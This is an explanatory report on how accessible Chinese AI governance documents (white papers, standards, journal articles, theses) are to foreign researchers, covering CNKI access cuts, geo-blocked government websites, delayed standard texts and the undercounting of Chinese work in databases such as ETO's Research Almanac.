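# How visible Chinese technical AI governance work is to foreign researchers

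## Who publishes Chinese technical AI governance work, and in what form

Technical AI governance is technical work that supports the oversight of artificial intelligence, such as model evaluations, standards, risk frameworks and monitoring tools. In China, much of it comes from think tanks, committees and laboratories with close ties to the state. They publish a large share of it in Chinese on their own websites, rather than in journals or on preprint servers (public archives where researchers post papers without waiting for journal review). Librarians call such documents grey literature. Foreign researchers interested in how Chinese institutions test models, or which risks they worry about, often know this work only through translations, newsletter summaries or colleagues who read Chinese.

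### The institutions

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It publishes white papers and research reports and has tested AI systems as a third party since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of the Chinese bodies that most resemble the British and American AI safety institutes. CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which it recruits companies for its tests and voluntary pledges.

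TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts the documents that Chinese developers use to check their own models. In September 2024 it issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary catalogue of risks and countermeasures. A second version followed a year later. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the new version includes the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons among the risks and kill switches among the countermeasures.

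Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research institution whose main job is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical advances. For safety work, it builds benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for ranking models.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 on the margins of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government but does not test models itself. Its output is mainly meetings and joint statements.

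The four overlap a good deal. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab both belong to CnAISDA. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety with the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT as one of four vice-chairs, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. So one expert's views may appear in a Chinese standard, a Chinese research report and an English preprint, and a foreigner who searches the usual databases will probably find only the preprint.

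All four also work on *anquan* (安全), a word that means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to separate the harm a model might do by itself from the harm an attacker might do with it or to it, but *anquan* covers both. Chinese tests of *anquan* often include politically forbidden content as well. The word's breadth also causes problems when translating from English into Chinese. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The two names would be the same in Chinese, and CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), roughly "Research Report on AI Safety/Security Governance", gives both in English when it mentions the change.

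### What they publish

A white paper is a report that an institution issues under its own name, without journal peer review. Chinese institutions also call such reports "blue papers" or "research reports". CAICT's 2026 report is typical. Its foreword is addressed to industry, which CAICT believes urgently needs a framework for action. The report provides one, with management and technical measures for developing, deploying and using a model, and cases from finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecoms.

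In the report's foreword, CAICT thanks twelve outside organisations by name for guidance and support, four of them universities or research institutes and eight companies. But Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile are on that list and also appear in the report as examples of good practice, so this is closer to consultation than to independent review. CAICT mentions no referees in the foreword, but it asks readers to send criticism. Other white papers have even fewer outsiders left to check them, because many potential reviewers are partners in the work. In September 2025 China Telecom released one on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Its partners, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025), included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Huawei, Ant Group, two universities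 and a security journal.

Standards come out in stages, and their main readers are compliance staff at companies. The standards are voluntary, but developers of generative AI services must complete a safety self-assessment to register under binding rules, and the requirements for that assessment largely follow a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk from the same year, Ng explains how TC260 then began to turn the document into a more authoritative national standard. The committee publishes drafts of national standards for comment, which exposes them to more outside criticism than a white paper gets before release, but also leaves several versions in circulation. The February document urged providers to watch for long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, while the first draft of the national standard, published in May, left them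 out, so anyone who has read only one of the two will have a wrong idea of where TC260 stood.

CAICT posts evaluation results on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, and gathers some of them in reports. For the 2026 round, companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that firms take part largely because a score helps them show buyers the quality of their products. CAICT withholds the models' names in most of the results it publishes, so others can't easily repeat the tests. Singer and colleagues also find the quality and nature of evaluations by CnAISDA's members sometimes unclear.

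Much of the legal and policy argument appears in Chinese journals. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences used a long journal essay to call for a comprehensive AI law and for giving the State Council the power to suspend dangerous projects. His likely readers are other jurists and the people who draft laws. Journals also publish some technical work. In 2021, Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab, co-wrote an article for the *Chinese Journal of Engineering Science* on countermeasures to the risks of artificial general intelligence. Journals have editors and usually referees, so someone outside the author's institution normally reads the text before it is published, though some journals review more strictly than others.

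Shanghai AI Lab usually publishes its benchmarks as English papers for specialists worldwide, on arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning. PACEbench, which the lab wrote with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, measures how well seven frontier models can break into computer networks. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not referee them. Some papers later pass a conference's review, but on the day of release a preprint has had no more peer review than a CAICT white paper. The preprint is easier to find because it is in English and databases index arXiv.

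### Why an institution would write in Chinese

CAICT writes little in English, though it follows English-language research. The footnotes of its 2026 report cite preprints, as well as web pages from Anthropic, OpenAI and the American safety group Palisade Research.

A profile on the website of GSA, a trade association for mobile suppliers, calls CAICT "a specialized think-tank for the government" and a development platform for industry. DigiChina (2018), a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes CAICT departments that advise industry on standards and technical trials. The foreword of the 2026 report refers to Chinese industrial practice and the needs of Chinese companies. These sources indicate whom CAICT serves, but the foreword doesn't explain why the report is in Chinese. The likely reason is that the officials and compliance managers who can act on it read Chinese.

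Speed probably matters too. The report is dated January 2026 and discusses draft rules on companion-style AI services that it dates to the same month, and few journals could have published it that quickly. Career rewards may also differ, since a university laboratory depends on citations and a ministry's think tank can show its value in other ways, but this is a guess about CAICT's staff that its documents don't establish.

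The intended reader seems to explain the choice of language better than the subject matter does. CAICT's safety benchmark consists of Chinese-language questions and covers content that Chinese rules forbid, which seems a good reason to report on it in Chinese. But Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES benchmark also tests models in Chinese, partly on traditional values such as harmony and benevolence, and the lab described it in an English paper. CAICT's own conduct also supports this explanation. In July 2025, CAICT led the release of a framework of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies at a CnAISDA session in Shanghai with many foreign guests. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, printed the full text in both languages. Length may also have played a part, since a short list of commitments is much easier to translate than a long report.

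CAICT shows little sign of wanting to keep foreigners from its reports. The copyright notice in the 2026 report lets others reprint or excerpt the text if they name the source. An English page, CAICT's *Collection of 2023 white papers*, offers the whole year's output for download under English titles, with a note that the papers are in Chinese. CAICT evidently thought some foreign visitors might want them.

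### From release to citation

Before a foreign researcher can use a Chinese document, it normally has to pass seven steps.

1. Release: the institution makes the document public. The date on the cover can mislead here. CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) bears the date December 2023 but reached the website only on 4 February 2024.
2. Access: a reader abroad can open the page and download the file.
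3. Indexing: a database or search engine lists the document, so that people who have never heard of it can find it.
4. Selection: an intermediary, meaning a person or organisation that translates or summarises Chinese documents for foreigners, decides that this one is worth the effort.
5. Translation: someone puts it into English, whole or in part. CSET (2023), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists seven Chinese white papers on the AI industry that it has translated in full.
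6. Reading: researchers in the field look at the translation or the original, and make out what the authors meant.
7. Citation: they use it in work of their own, where others can come across it.

The steps don't always happen in this order. For example, a newsletter may cover a report before any database lists it. A document can also stall at any step.

CAICT's 2026 report reached English readers through a partial translation. CAICT published it as a PDF on its own site, with an in-house serial number, rather than in a journal that a citation database might index. Subscribers to Ding's ChinAI newsletter voted by a large margin for him to cover it, though he had hoped they would choose an article about people who resist AI. He translated the first half of a slide version of the main points and asked for volunteers to help with the full report. The slides differ slightly from the report. For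 example, a slide on the risks of open-source software names a hacking tool called KawaiiGPT, while the corresponding paragraph of the report makes the general point without naming a tool. The available example of citation is older. Ding translated two chapters of CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023) soon after it came out, and about a year later Elmgren and Guest cited the Chinese original and pointed readers to his partial translation.

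Foreign researchers who read Chinese can find and read documents without anyone translating or selecting them. Elmgren and Guest searched in Mandarin on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou, and then separately within Chinese government sites, combining "AI *anquan*" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. Singer and colleagues went through hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents and held dozens of interviews. These researchers still depend on the search engine listing a document and on the file opening. They also sometimes use intermediaries. Elmgren and Guest, for example, looked through English-language reporting on China, including Concordia AI's, for the names of institutions to look up.

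## Which documents can be opened from outside China

Whether foreign researchers can open a Chinese document depends mostly on where its publisher put it. Journal articles and theses go into CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the largest database of Chinese academic publications, which libraries pay to access. White papers are free to download from their publishers' websites, unless a site blocks foreign visitors or the connection fails. Foreigners can't read the final text of a national standard until the committee that drafted it, or someone else with a copy, puts it online.

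### CNKI and the rules on data exports

The CNKI database holds about 95 per cent of all academic literature in Chinese, according to an estimate in *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*, an essay from Ithaka S+R, an American research group that works with libraries. In June 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, announced a cybersecurity review of CNKI. The regulator said the database held a lot of personal information, important data on industries such as telecoms and healthcare, and sensitive information on scientific achievements. New rules that took effect on 1 September require companies to pass a government security assessment before they send important data, or personal information in bulk, out of the country.

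Kyoto University Library's *Suspension of the use of Chinese Doctoral and Master Dissertation* (2023), a notice to readers, attributes the suspension of access to theses from 1 April 2023 to the export rules. CNKI had about 1,600 institutional users outside mainland China. Georgetown University, which houses CSET, was among those that lost access, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023).

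In May 2023, four librarians' associations protested that libraries could no longer download theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics (Council on East Asian Libraries, *Joint statement*, 2023). They objected in particular that libraries had lost material they already owned in perpetuity.

The main journals database stayed open, so foreign readers could still open most of the legal and policy articles on AI. William Hurst, a China specialist at Cambridge, told Times Higher Education he suspected that officials were worried about documents going abroad without peer review or state vetting (*China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'*, 2023). That would explain why the block covered theses but not journals, though the regulator never confirmed it.

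The closed collections reopened at different times in different places. The dates below come from the University of Hong Kong Libraries' notice *Partial Suspension of CNKI Services* (2023, later updated) and from *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024), a chart by East View, which distributes CNKI in North America and Britain.

| Collection | Reopened at HKU Libraries | Reopened for East View's customers |
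|---|---|---|
| Theses | 1 July 2023 | April 2024 (three of ten subject series in March, for testing) |
| Conference papers | 1 July 2023 | By March 2024 |
| Legal database | 1 April 2024 | By March 2024 |
| Statistical yearbooks | 1 April 2024 | By March 2024 |
| Chinese standards | Never closed | By March 2024 |
| Patents | No date given | Still closed in April 2024 |
| Citations database | Service ended | Still closed in April 2024 |

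The University of Toronto library still posts the March 2024 version of East View's chart, which makes access look more limited than it is. In that version, theses in seven of the ten subject series remain closed, and subscribers to the Academic Reference bundle can see only abstracts and index entries for them. Most theses on AI governance would probably fall into two of the closed series. East View's product sheet, *China Doctoral Dissertations (CDMD-CDFD)* (2024), lists these as series I (electronics and information science) and series G (politics, military affairs and law). So for about a year, East View's customers could not download a computer scientist's thesis on testing models or a lawyer's thesis on regulating them.

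Both series reopened a month later. *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), from the University of California's digital library (CDL), describes the thesis database as "fully restored, including all series". Access seems to have lasted. East View's *China Master's Theses (CDMD-CMFD)* (2025) shows that the distributor was still offering master's theses in all ten series in November 2025. In 2026, PolyU Library's *China Doctoral Dissertations Full-text Database & China Masters' Theses Full-Text Database* lists doctoral and master's theses as available online to staff and students of Hong Kong Polytechnic University. A sales sheet and a library catalogue can't prove that every thesis opens, but neither mentions a closed subject.

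Access now depends more on what a library has paid for. The University of California subscribes to four of the ten thesis series, including politics and law but not electronics and information science. A researcher at Berkeley can therefore open a law thesis on AI regulation through the university, but not a technical thesis on how to evaluate a model. Journal subscriptions can be incomplete too. The University of Manchester says its library is one of only two in the UK with all ten subjects of CNKI's journals database. Small AI safety organisations outside universities may well have no subscription.

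Some journal articles have also disappeared for reasons unrelated to data exports. China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into CNKI in May 2022, and copyright problems that emerged from it led CNKI to withdraw articles and whole journals. *No More Losing Access* (Seufert and He, 2024), a talk by librarians at Princeton and Berkeley, describes two years of such removals. CNKI also removes the withdrawn articles from its search results, so readers can't tell that they exist. The librarians' associations had asked CNKI to keep the index entries even when it removed the text. The California library says that most of the journal content is unaffected and that the distributor has found it hard to track the gaps. The number of missing articles on AI is unknown.

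### Government websites

The best evidence on websites comes from *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026). Vincent Brussee, a researcher at Leiden University, studied how often Chinese government sites refuse foreign visitors, a practice known as geo-blocking. This is the reverse of the Great Firewall, the system that keeps Chinese internet users from many foreign sites.

In November 2025 he tried all 13,508 websites in China's official register of government sites, using proxies on home internet connections in 14 countries and regions. One of these was Shanghai, which served as a baseline because a site that also fails there is probably broken. Each site got three attempts of up to 15 seconds.

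From Shanghai, 91.3 per cent of the sites opened. About two thirds opened from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and just under half opened from everywhere else, ranging from 46.7 per cent in the Netherlands to 49.7 per cent in South Africa.

Brussee attributes most of the failures to poor connections. Between 38 and 40 per cent of requests from outside mainland China timed out. He traced one from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi. It entered China quickly, then went back and forth between Guangdong, Beijing and Shanxi without reaching the server. Sites far from the main internet gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou tend to time out most, but sites in Xinjiang and Tibet don't time out very often. Brussee would expect to find time-outs in those politically sensitive regions if the government were using them to hide information. Officials also have little reason to fix slow foreign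 connections, because inspectors can fail a site that loads too slowly inside China but don't have to test it from abroad.

Deliberate blocking was much less common. Between 5.5 and 7 per cent of sites returned a "forbidden" message to foreign visitors. Another 2 to 3 per cent had set up their domain names so that only name servers in China could find them. Together, the two methods made 8.3 per cent of sites, or 1,125, inaccessible from the United States. Brussee extrapolates to a headline figure of roughly 10 per cent, because some of the sites that timed out would probably also have refused foreign visitors if the request had arrived.

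Provincial and city governments do most of the blocking. Anhui has consistently blocked foreign visitors from at least 51 sub-domains since October 2022, and Henan does the same on 41. Jiangxi blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 and later reopened them. Links to local AI policy documents could therefore stop working for foreign researchers from one month to the next.

The register covers 63 national and ministerial organs and 534 departments below them. Brussee found that national sites opened from abroad more often than local ones. However, the Supreme People's Court has blocked access to its Chinese-language site from outside the mainland since September 2023, which makes it harder to follow Chinese court cases on AI from abroad. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, blocked most foreign visitors to its site for three days in May 2024.

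More ministries' websites may have become unreachable from abroad since Brussee's test. In *China's 'Reverse Firewall'*, Li (June 2026) reported that the websites of the Central Party School and the ministries of civil affairs, natural resources and housing could no longer be reached from many places abroad. Li contributes to The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, and doesn't name the technical specialists behind the claim, so the claim needs confirmation. None of the three ministries leads on AI regulation.

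Brussee's article doesn't mention CAICT or TC260. His register lists the websites of government organs, which may not include a think tank like CAICT or a standards committee like TC260. The industry ministry, which oversees CAICT, should be in the sample, but its result wouldn't show whether CAICT's own site opens. Brussee's figures therefore don't show that half of CAICT's reports are inaccessible from abroad. Foreign researchers have cited CAICT's originals, and CSET took the Chinese text of at least one standard from TC260's website. Some foreign readers have evidently been able to open both sites, though this doesn't show that the sites open reliably from every country.

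CAICT also seems to have less reason to block foreign readers than local officials do. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, warned that outsiders could piece together state secrets from separate items of published government data. Brussee thinks that warnings like this and inspections that punish leaks push local officials towards blocking, though he calls his evidence circumstantial. CAICT already allows reprints of its white papers, so it would gain little by blocking foreign access to them.

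### Standards without a public text

A Chinese national standard becomes official when the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issue it under a number, but the public may have to wait for the text. In a summary of its translations from 19 December 2025, CSET (2025) wrote that China's standards body had "taken a step backward in transparency" and often delayed publishing the full text of new generative AI safety standards for months.

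CSET's complaint is based on three standards, all issued on 25 April 2025 and in force since 1 November. One sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and builds on TC260's technical document of February 2024. TC260 posted this standard on 30 June, 66 days after it was issued, according to the source note in CSET's translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Another covers data annotation, in which people label or write the examples that a model learns from, and the third covers data for training and fine-tuning. CSET still hadn't seen a public copy of the final text of these last two when it published its summary, seven weeks after they took effect.

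MLex, a news service that covers regulation, hosts the complete Chinese texts of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) and *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). Both were in circulation well before CSET's summary, as the MLex folder is dated 23 May 2025. The folder also contains the agency's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), so MLex apparently had that standard more than five weeks before TC260 posted it. MLex writes mainly for paying subscribers, which may be why CSET missed the files. It is unclear whether TC260 has posted the two companion standards on its own site.

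These texts contain the detail a foreign researcher would need to compare Chinese practice with practice elsewhere. The annotation standard recommends that at least 3 per cent of a developer's annotated data deal with safety, with at least 200 items for each type of risk. If more than 5 per cent of the safety items in a batch fail inspection, the developer must discard the batch. The training data standard bars developers from using a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items of the pre-training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent of those items must be free of the listed risks. Developers who use foreign data must mix in a "reasonable proportion" of Chinese data, but the standard gives no figure.

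A document can also be harder to use when it refers to another that is unavailable. Both companion standards refer to a list of risks in an appendix of the basic requirements. Until that appendix came out, a reader of the training data standard would have known the 5 per cent limit but not exactly what counted towards it.

Drafts fill part of the gap. TC260 published drafts of both companion standards for comment in April 2024, and CSET was still translating them in the autumn of 2025. But a final text can differ a good deal from its draft. CSET notes in its introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of the final basic requirements, that the final version has much more detail on good practice than the draft it had translated earlier. The additions include procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission.

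Some standards reach foreign readers quickly. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) on 28 February 2025, and the American law firm Sidley posted a copy dated 14 March, more than five months before the standard took effect. The labelling standard is mandatory and the three delayed standards are voluntary, which may explain the difference, though four cases are too few to be sure. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), a voluntary standard on how to test large models, is on the open website of Sichuan University's library. It came into force the day it was issued, so even a short delay in access means that a standard like this applies before outsiders can read it.

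### Which barrier matters most

The delay in publishing standards probably matters most for technical AI governance. It affects few documents, but Chinese developers check their models and data against them, and neither a library subscription nor a better connection gives access to a text that nobody has posted. Drafts and unofficial copies limit the harm. A foreign specialist who knew where to look could have read all three April 2025 standards within about a month.

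Researchers who study Chinese legal scholarship on AI would rank the barriers differently, because CNKI subscriptions and missing articles affect their work every day. For local regulation, website access is the main problem. It could become the main problem for national AI policy too if the industry ministry or TC260 began to block foreign visitors, which either could do overnight.

These barriers do little to explain why foreigners overlook CAICT white papers, which are normally free to download. Shanghai AI Lab's English preprints don't face the barriers at all, because they are on arXiv, whose servers are outside China.

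## What research databases and literature reviews count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, produces one of the most systematic counts of AI safety research. Its free website, the *Research Almanac*, shows how many AI safety articles each country publishes and how often other researchers cite them. The site covers English-language research, so a Chinese-language report can be free to download anywhere in the world and still add nothing to China's total. ETO states this limit on the home page, but people who copy a figure into a policy brief can easily leave it out.

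### How ETO counts an article

The Almanac takes its data from the Merged Academic Corpus, a larger database with records of more than 280 million scholarly articles. Licences prevent ETO from publishing the corpus, but ETO's *Documentation* for it describes the method in detail. The records come from five sources: The Lens, a commercial index of academic literature; OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which are free indexes; arXiv, which supplies preprints; and Papers with Code, a free platform that supplies articles on machine learning. ETO then merges duplicate records.

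ETO defines an article as a peer-reviewed publication, a working paper or another work that appears in a journal, on a preprint server or in a similar venue. Articles don't need peer review, but a text published only on an institution's own website doesn't count.

The Almanac leaves out every article that has neither an English title nor an English abstract. An article written in Chinese therefore counts as "English-language" if its journal printed an English abstract. ETO explains in its *Documentation* for the Almanac that Chinese policies have made it difficult to get data on Chinese-language publications. Its corpus contains so few of these that ETO limited the Almanac to English. ETO also says that translating all the missing titles and abstracts would cost too much.

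Next, ETO uses one set of models to pick out AI articles published since 2010 and a separate classifier to find those about safety. It trained the models on arXiv papers, which carry subject tags chosen by their authors and corrected by arXiv's editors. To build the classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked the ones about AI safety, which they defined to include robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment (making a system's goals match human values). They wrote 83 labelling rules, most based on keywords, applied them to these articles and another 15,000, and trained the classifier on the results.

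The classifier has a precision of 73.1 per cent and a recall of 79.8 per cent, so about 73 of every 100 articles it selects are about AI safety by ETO's definition, and it finds about 80 of every 100 articles that meet that definition. People also disagree about what counts as AI safety. When other CSET researchers labelled 256 of the same articles, they agreed with the original labels only 75 per cent of the time.

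These errors partly cancel out in the totals. The Almanac lists 6,772 Chinese articles for 2019 to 2024. If the classifier is as accurate on those as it was in ETO's test, about 4,950 of them concern AI safety and it missed another 1,250, so the true number would be about 6,200. But the recall figure doesn't account for articles that never reached the classifier, either because ETO didn't obtain them or because they have no English title or abstract.

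ETO credits an article to a country if at least one author gives an affiliation there. An article by authors in Beijing and Boston counts once for China and once for the United States. An article without affiliations counts towards the world total but not towards any country's.

### Where Chinese documents drop out

CAICT publishes its reports on its own website, so they aren't articles in ETO's sense, and none of the five sources would normally supply them to the corpus. CAICT gave its 2023 white papers English titles, which would satisfy the language rule, but that rule only matters for documents already in the corpus.

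TC260 standards are excluded at the same stage, because ETO's sources collect scholarly literature, which doesn't include standards. Language isn't the obstacle, since Chinese national standards have English titles.

The restriction to articles applies to every country. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their safety frameworks on their own websites, so the Almanac presumably misses those as well. Nobody seems to have measured how much of each country's work is published outside articles, so it is unclear whether the restriction undercounts China's work more than other countries'.

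A Chinese journal article counts as an article, but ETO may not have it. ETO warns that many Chinese publications appear only in journals that its sources don't include. Earlier versions of the corpus covered these journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to them. ETO doesn't name the supplier, but it is probably CNKI, which cut off some services to Georgetown. University readers could still access CNKI's journals, but a database like ETO's needs records in bulk.

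Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, measured how much of China's journal literature is in OpenAlex, one of ETO's five sources. They compared OpenAlex's coverage of the 1,987 journals on Peking University Library's list of core Chinese-language journals with that of Wanfang Data, a large Chinese database where one of the researchers works. OpenAlex had 734 of the journals, or 37 per cent, and only 24 per cent of the articles in those 734.

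Coverage is especially thin in politics and law, where much of the Chinese debate on regulating AI takes place. OpenAlex had 10 of the 66 core journals and about a fifth of the articles in those ten. If the other 56 journals publish about as many articles each, OpenAlex has roughly 3 per cent of the articles in the field. The same calculation gives about 9 per cent for industrial technology, the category in which Chinese libraries place computing. ETO's corpus may do better, because its other sources could fill some of the gaps. Zhang and colleagues also found 192,108 articles in OpenAlex with missing or incorrect journal details.

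The gap is widest in recent years, when most of the work on large models appeared. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) traced it to CNKI in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*. Of the Chinese publications that OpenAlex labels as English, between 60 and 70 per cent came from CNKI from 2003 to 2011, 34.7 per cent in 2014, and almost none by 2016. A chart based on OpenAlex therefore shows Chinese research collapsing between 2012 and 2016, while two commercial indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, show steady growth. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI restricted automated access from abroad, though they call their evidence circumstantial. If they are right, foreign databases began to lose Chinese articles years before the cybersecurity review of 2022.

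They also read a sample of the CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labelled as English, and found that 99 per cent were in Chinese. OpenAlex had based the label on their English titles and abstracts. ETO's rule is similar, so some of the Almanac's "English-language" articles are probably in Chinese too.

Even a journal article that gets into the corpus may not be counted as Chinese. About a third of the Chinese journal articles that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenAlex lacked the author affiliations that ETO needs to assign an article to a country. The classifiers, which learned to recognise AI research from arXiv papers, may well also miss a legal essay like Zhou Hui's.

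Shanghai AI Lab's paper on its FLAMES benchmark should pass every step because it is an English preprint on arXiv about the values of language models, a topic that fits ETO's definition of safety. The Almanac is therefore a fairly good guide to what Chinese laboratories publish for international specialists, but a poor guide to what Chinese think tanks and standards committees produce.

### What the figures show about China

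ETO lists the ten countries with the most AI safety articles and, separately, the ten with the largest number of highly cited ones. Eight countries appear in both lists. The last column of the table shows each country's highly cited articles as a share of all its articles.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited, as % of country's articles |
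|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 13.0 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 25.5 | 100 | 9.6% |

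ETO defines "highly cited" articles as the most-cited tenth of each year's articles. The numbers fit this definition. If the 11,829 American articles are 21 per cent of the total, there are about 56,000 articles worldwide. If the 1,643 highly cited American articles are 30 per cent of all highly cited articles, as ETO reports, there are about 5,500 highly cited articles, or roughly a tenth of the total.

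When Chinese researchers publish work with an English title or abstract in a place that the databases cover, it is almost as likely as American work to become one of the most cited articles of its year. China would have needed only about 25 more highly cited articles to match the American rate.

Articles with authors in both countries count for both, which brings the two rates closer together. ETO doesn't show who cites each article, so some of the Chinese articles may owe their position mainly to citations from other Chinese researchers. Authors may also choose to write up their strongest work in English. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often foreigners would cite a CAICT report if it were in English, or whether they judge Chinese and American work by the same standard.

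China looks much weaker on average citations, with 35.5 per article against 48.1 for the United States. Chinese output grew by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 per cent for American output, and part of the gap is probably because more of the Chinese articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. ETO avoids this problem in its highly cited group by selecting articles year by year. A few very highly cited American papers also raise the US average. Within the highly cited group, American articles average 235.3 citations and Chinese ones 171.8. Outside it, the averages work out at about 18 and 14.

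Gaps in the databases may lower the Chinese average further. Only 7 per cent of the Chinese journal articles that Zhang and colleagues examined in OpenAlex had any references listed there, so when a Chinese journal article cites a Chinese preprint, the citation will often go uncounted.

The ETO lists of organisations also leave out some that matter in China. Tsinghua University has 145 highly cited AI safety articles, more than any other organisation in the world, compared with 126 for Carnegie Mellon. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is also in the top ten, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the top ten companies. None of the lists include CAICT, TC260 or Shanghai AI Lab, which between them test models and write the standards. A foreign official who used the lists to decide whom to meet in Beijing would find Tsinghua but miss these three.

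Changes to a database can also distort trends. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, 40 per cent of the articles had American authors and 12 per cent had Chinese authors. The American share was 30 per cent in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, and is now 21 per cent, while China's has stayed at 12 per cent. The American decline is probably in large part a result of changes to the data, because the number of American articles fell from about 13,500 in the 2018 to 2023 count to 11,829 in the current one, even though American output was growing. In October 2025 ETO changed its data sources and its method of matching authors to organisations, which could explain such a fall.

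ETO's staff also drew a conclusion about China's priorities in both posts. They found Chinese authors less prevalent in AI safety research than in AI research as a whole, and noted that they had only looked at articles with English titles or abstracts. That limit wouldn't affect the comparison if Chinese safety work were as likely to appear in English as other Chinese AI research. But much of it comes from think tanks and committees that write for officials and companies at home. The shortfall may be real, but the Almanac probably makes it look larger than it is.

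### Literature reviews

Scholars who review a field often exclude Chinese documents too, usually because they can't read them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to collect every general classification of AI risks in one database, which they keep at MIT and still update. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They limited their Scopus search to English and excluded all non-English documents because they lacked the resources to find and translate them.

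Slattery and colleagues list 11 of the 74 documents in their database as Chinese, or 15 per cent, including two from universities in Hong Kong. Nine of the 11 are academic papers. The others are TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and a risk management framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The original search found neither framework, but experts later recommended both. Experts suggested 122 documents between May 2024 and December 2025, and Slattery and colleagues accepted 31. A Chinese institution's report can therefore get into the database if it has an English version and someone recommends it, but no CAICT report has.

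The rule applies to the language a document is written in, whatever language the models it covers use. One of the 11 is a 2023 preprint from Tsinghua, summarised in the AI Risk Repository's *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026). The Tsinghua researchers tested the safety of 15 models in Chinese, covering eight types of unsafe content and six types of attack. CAICT's reports on its own benchmark aren't eligible, because they are in Chinese.

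Slattery and colleagues would have excluded some Chinese documents even in translation, because they also leave out documents that cover a single sector or type of risk, and documents about how to assess risks rather than classify them. TC260's standards on training data and annotation would probably be excluded on those grounds. CAICT's broader reports on AI safety governance would have a better chance of inclusion.

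The language rule matters most when the reviewers point out gaps. They report that only 7 per cent of the frameworks cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3 per cent cover the welfare of AI systems. Those percentages describe what is available in English. The database can't show whether Chinese institutions neglect the same subjects.

An earlier review, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), included no documents from Chinese issuers. They compared 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines for AI, accepting documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Twenty came from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom and four from Japan. From these documents, they concluded that a "global convergence" was emerging around five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy.

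Jobin and colleagues concede that their collection may be biased towards English. They searched Google with English phrases such as "AI principles", which would have favoured English documents even without a formal rule about language. Yet they list Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia as underrepresented, but not China, so a reader could easily conclude that Chinese institutions had published no such documents.

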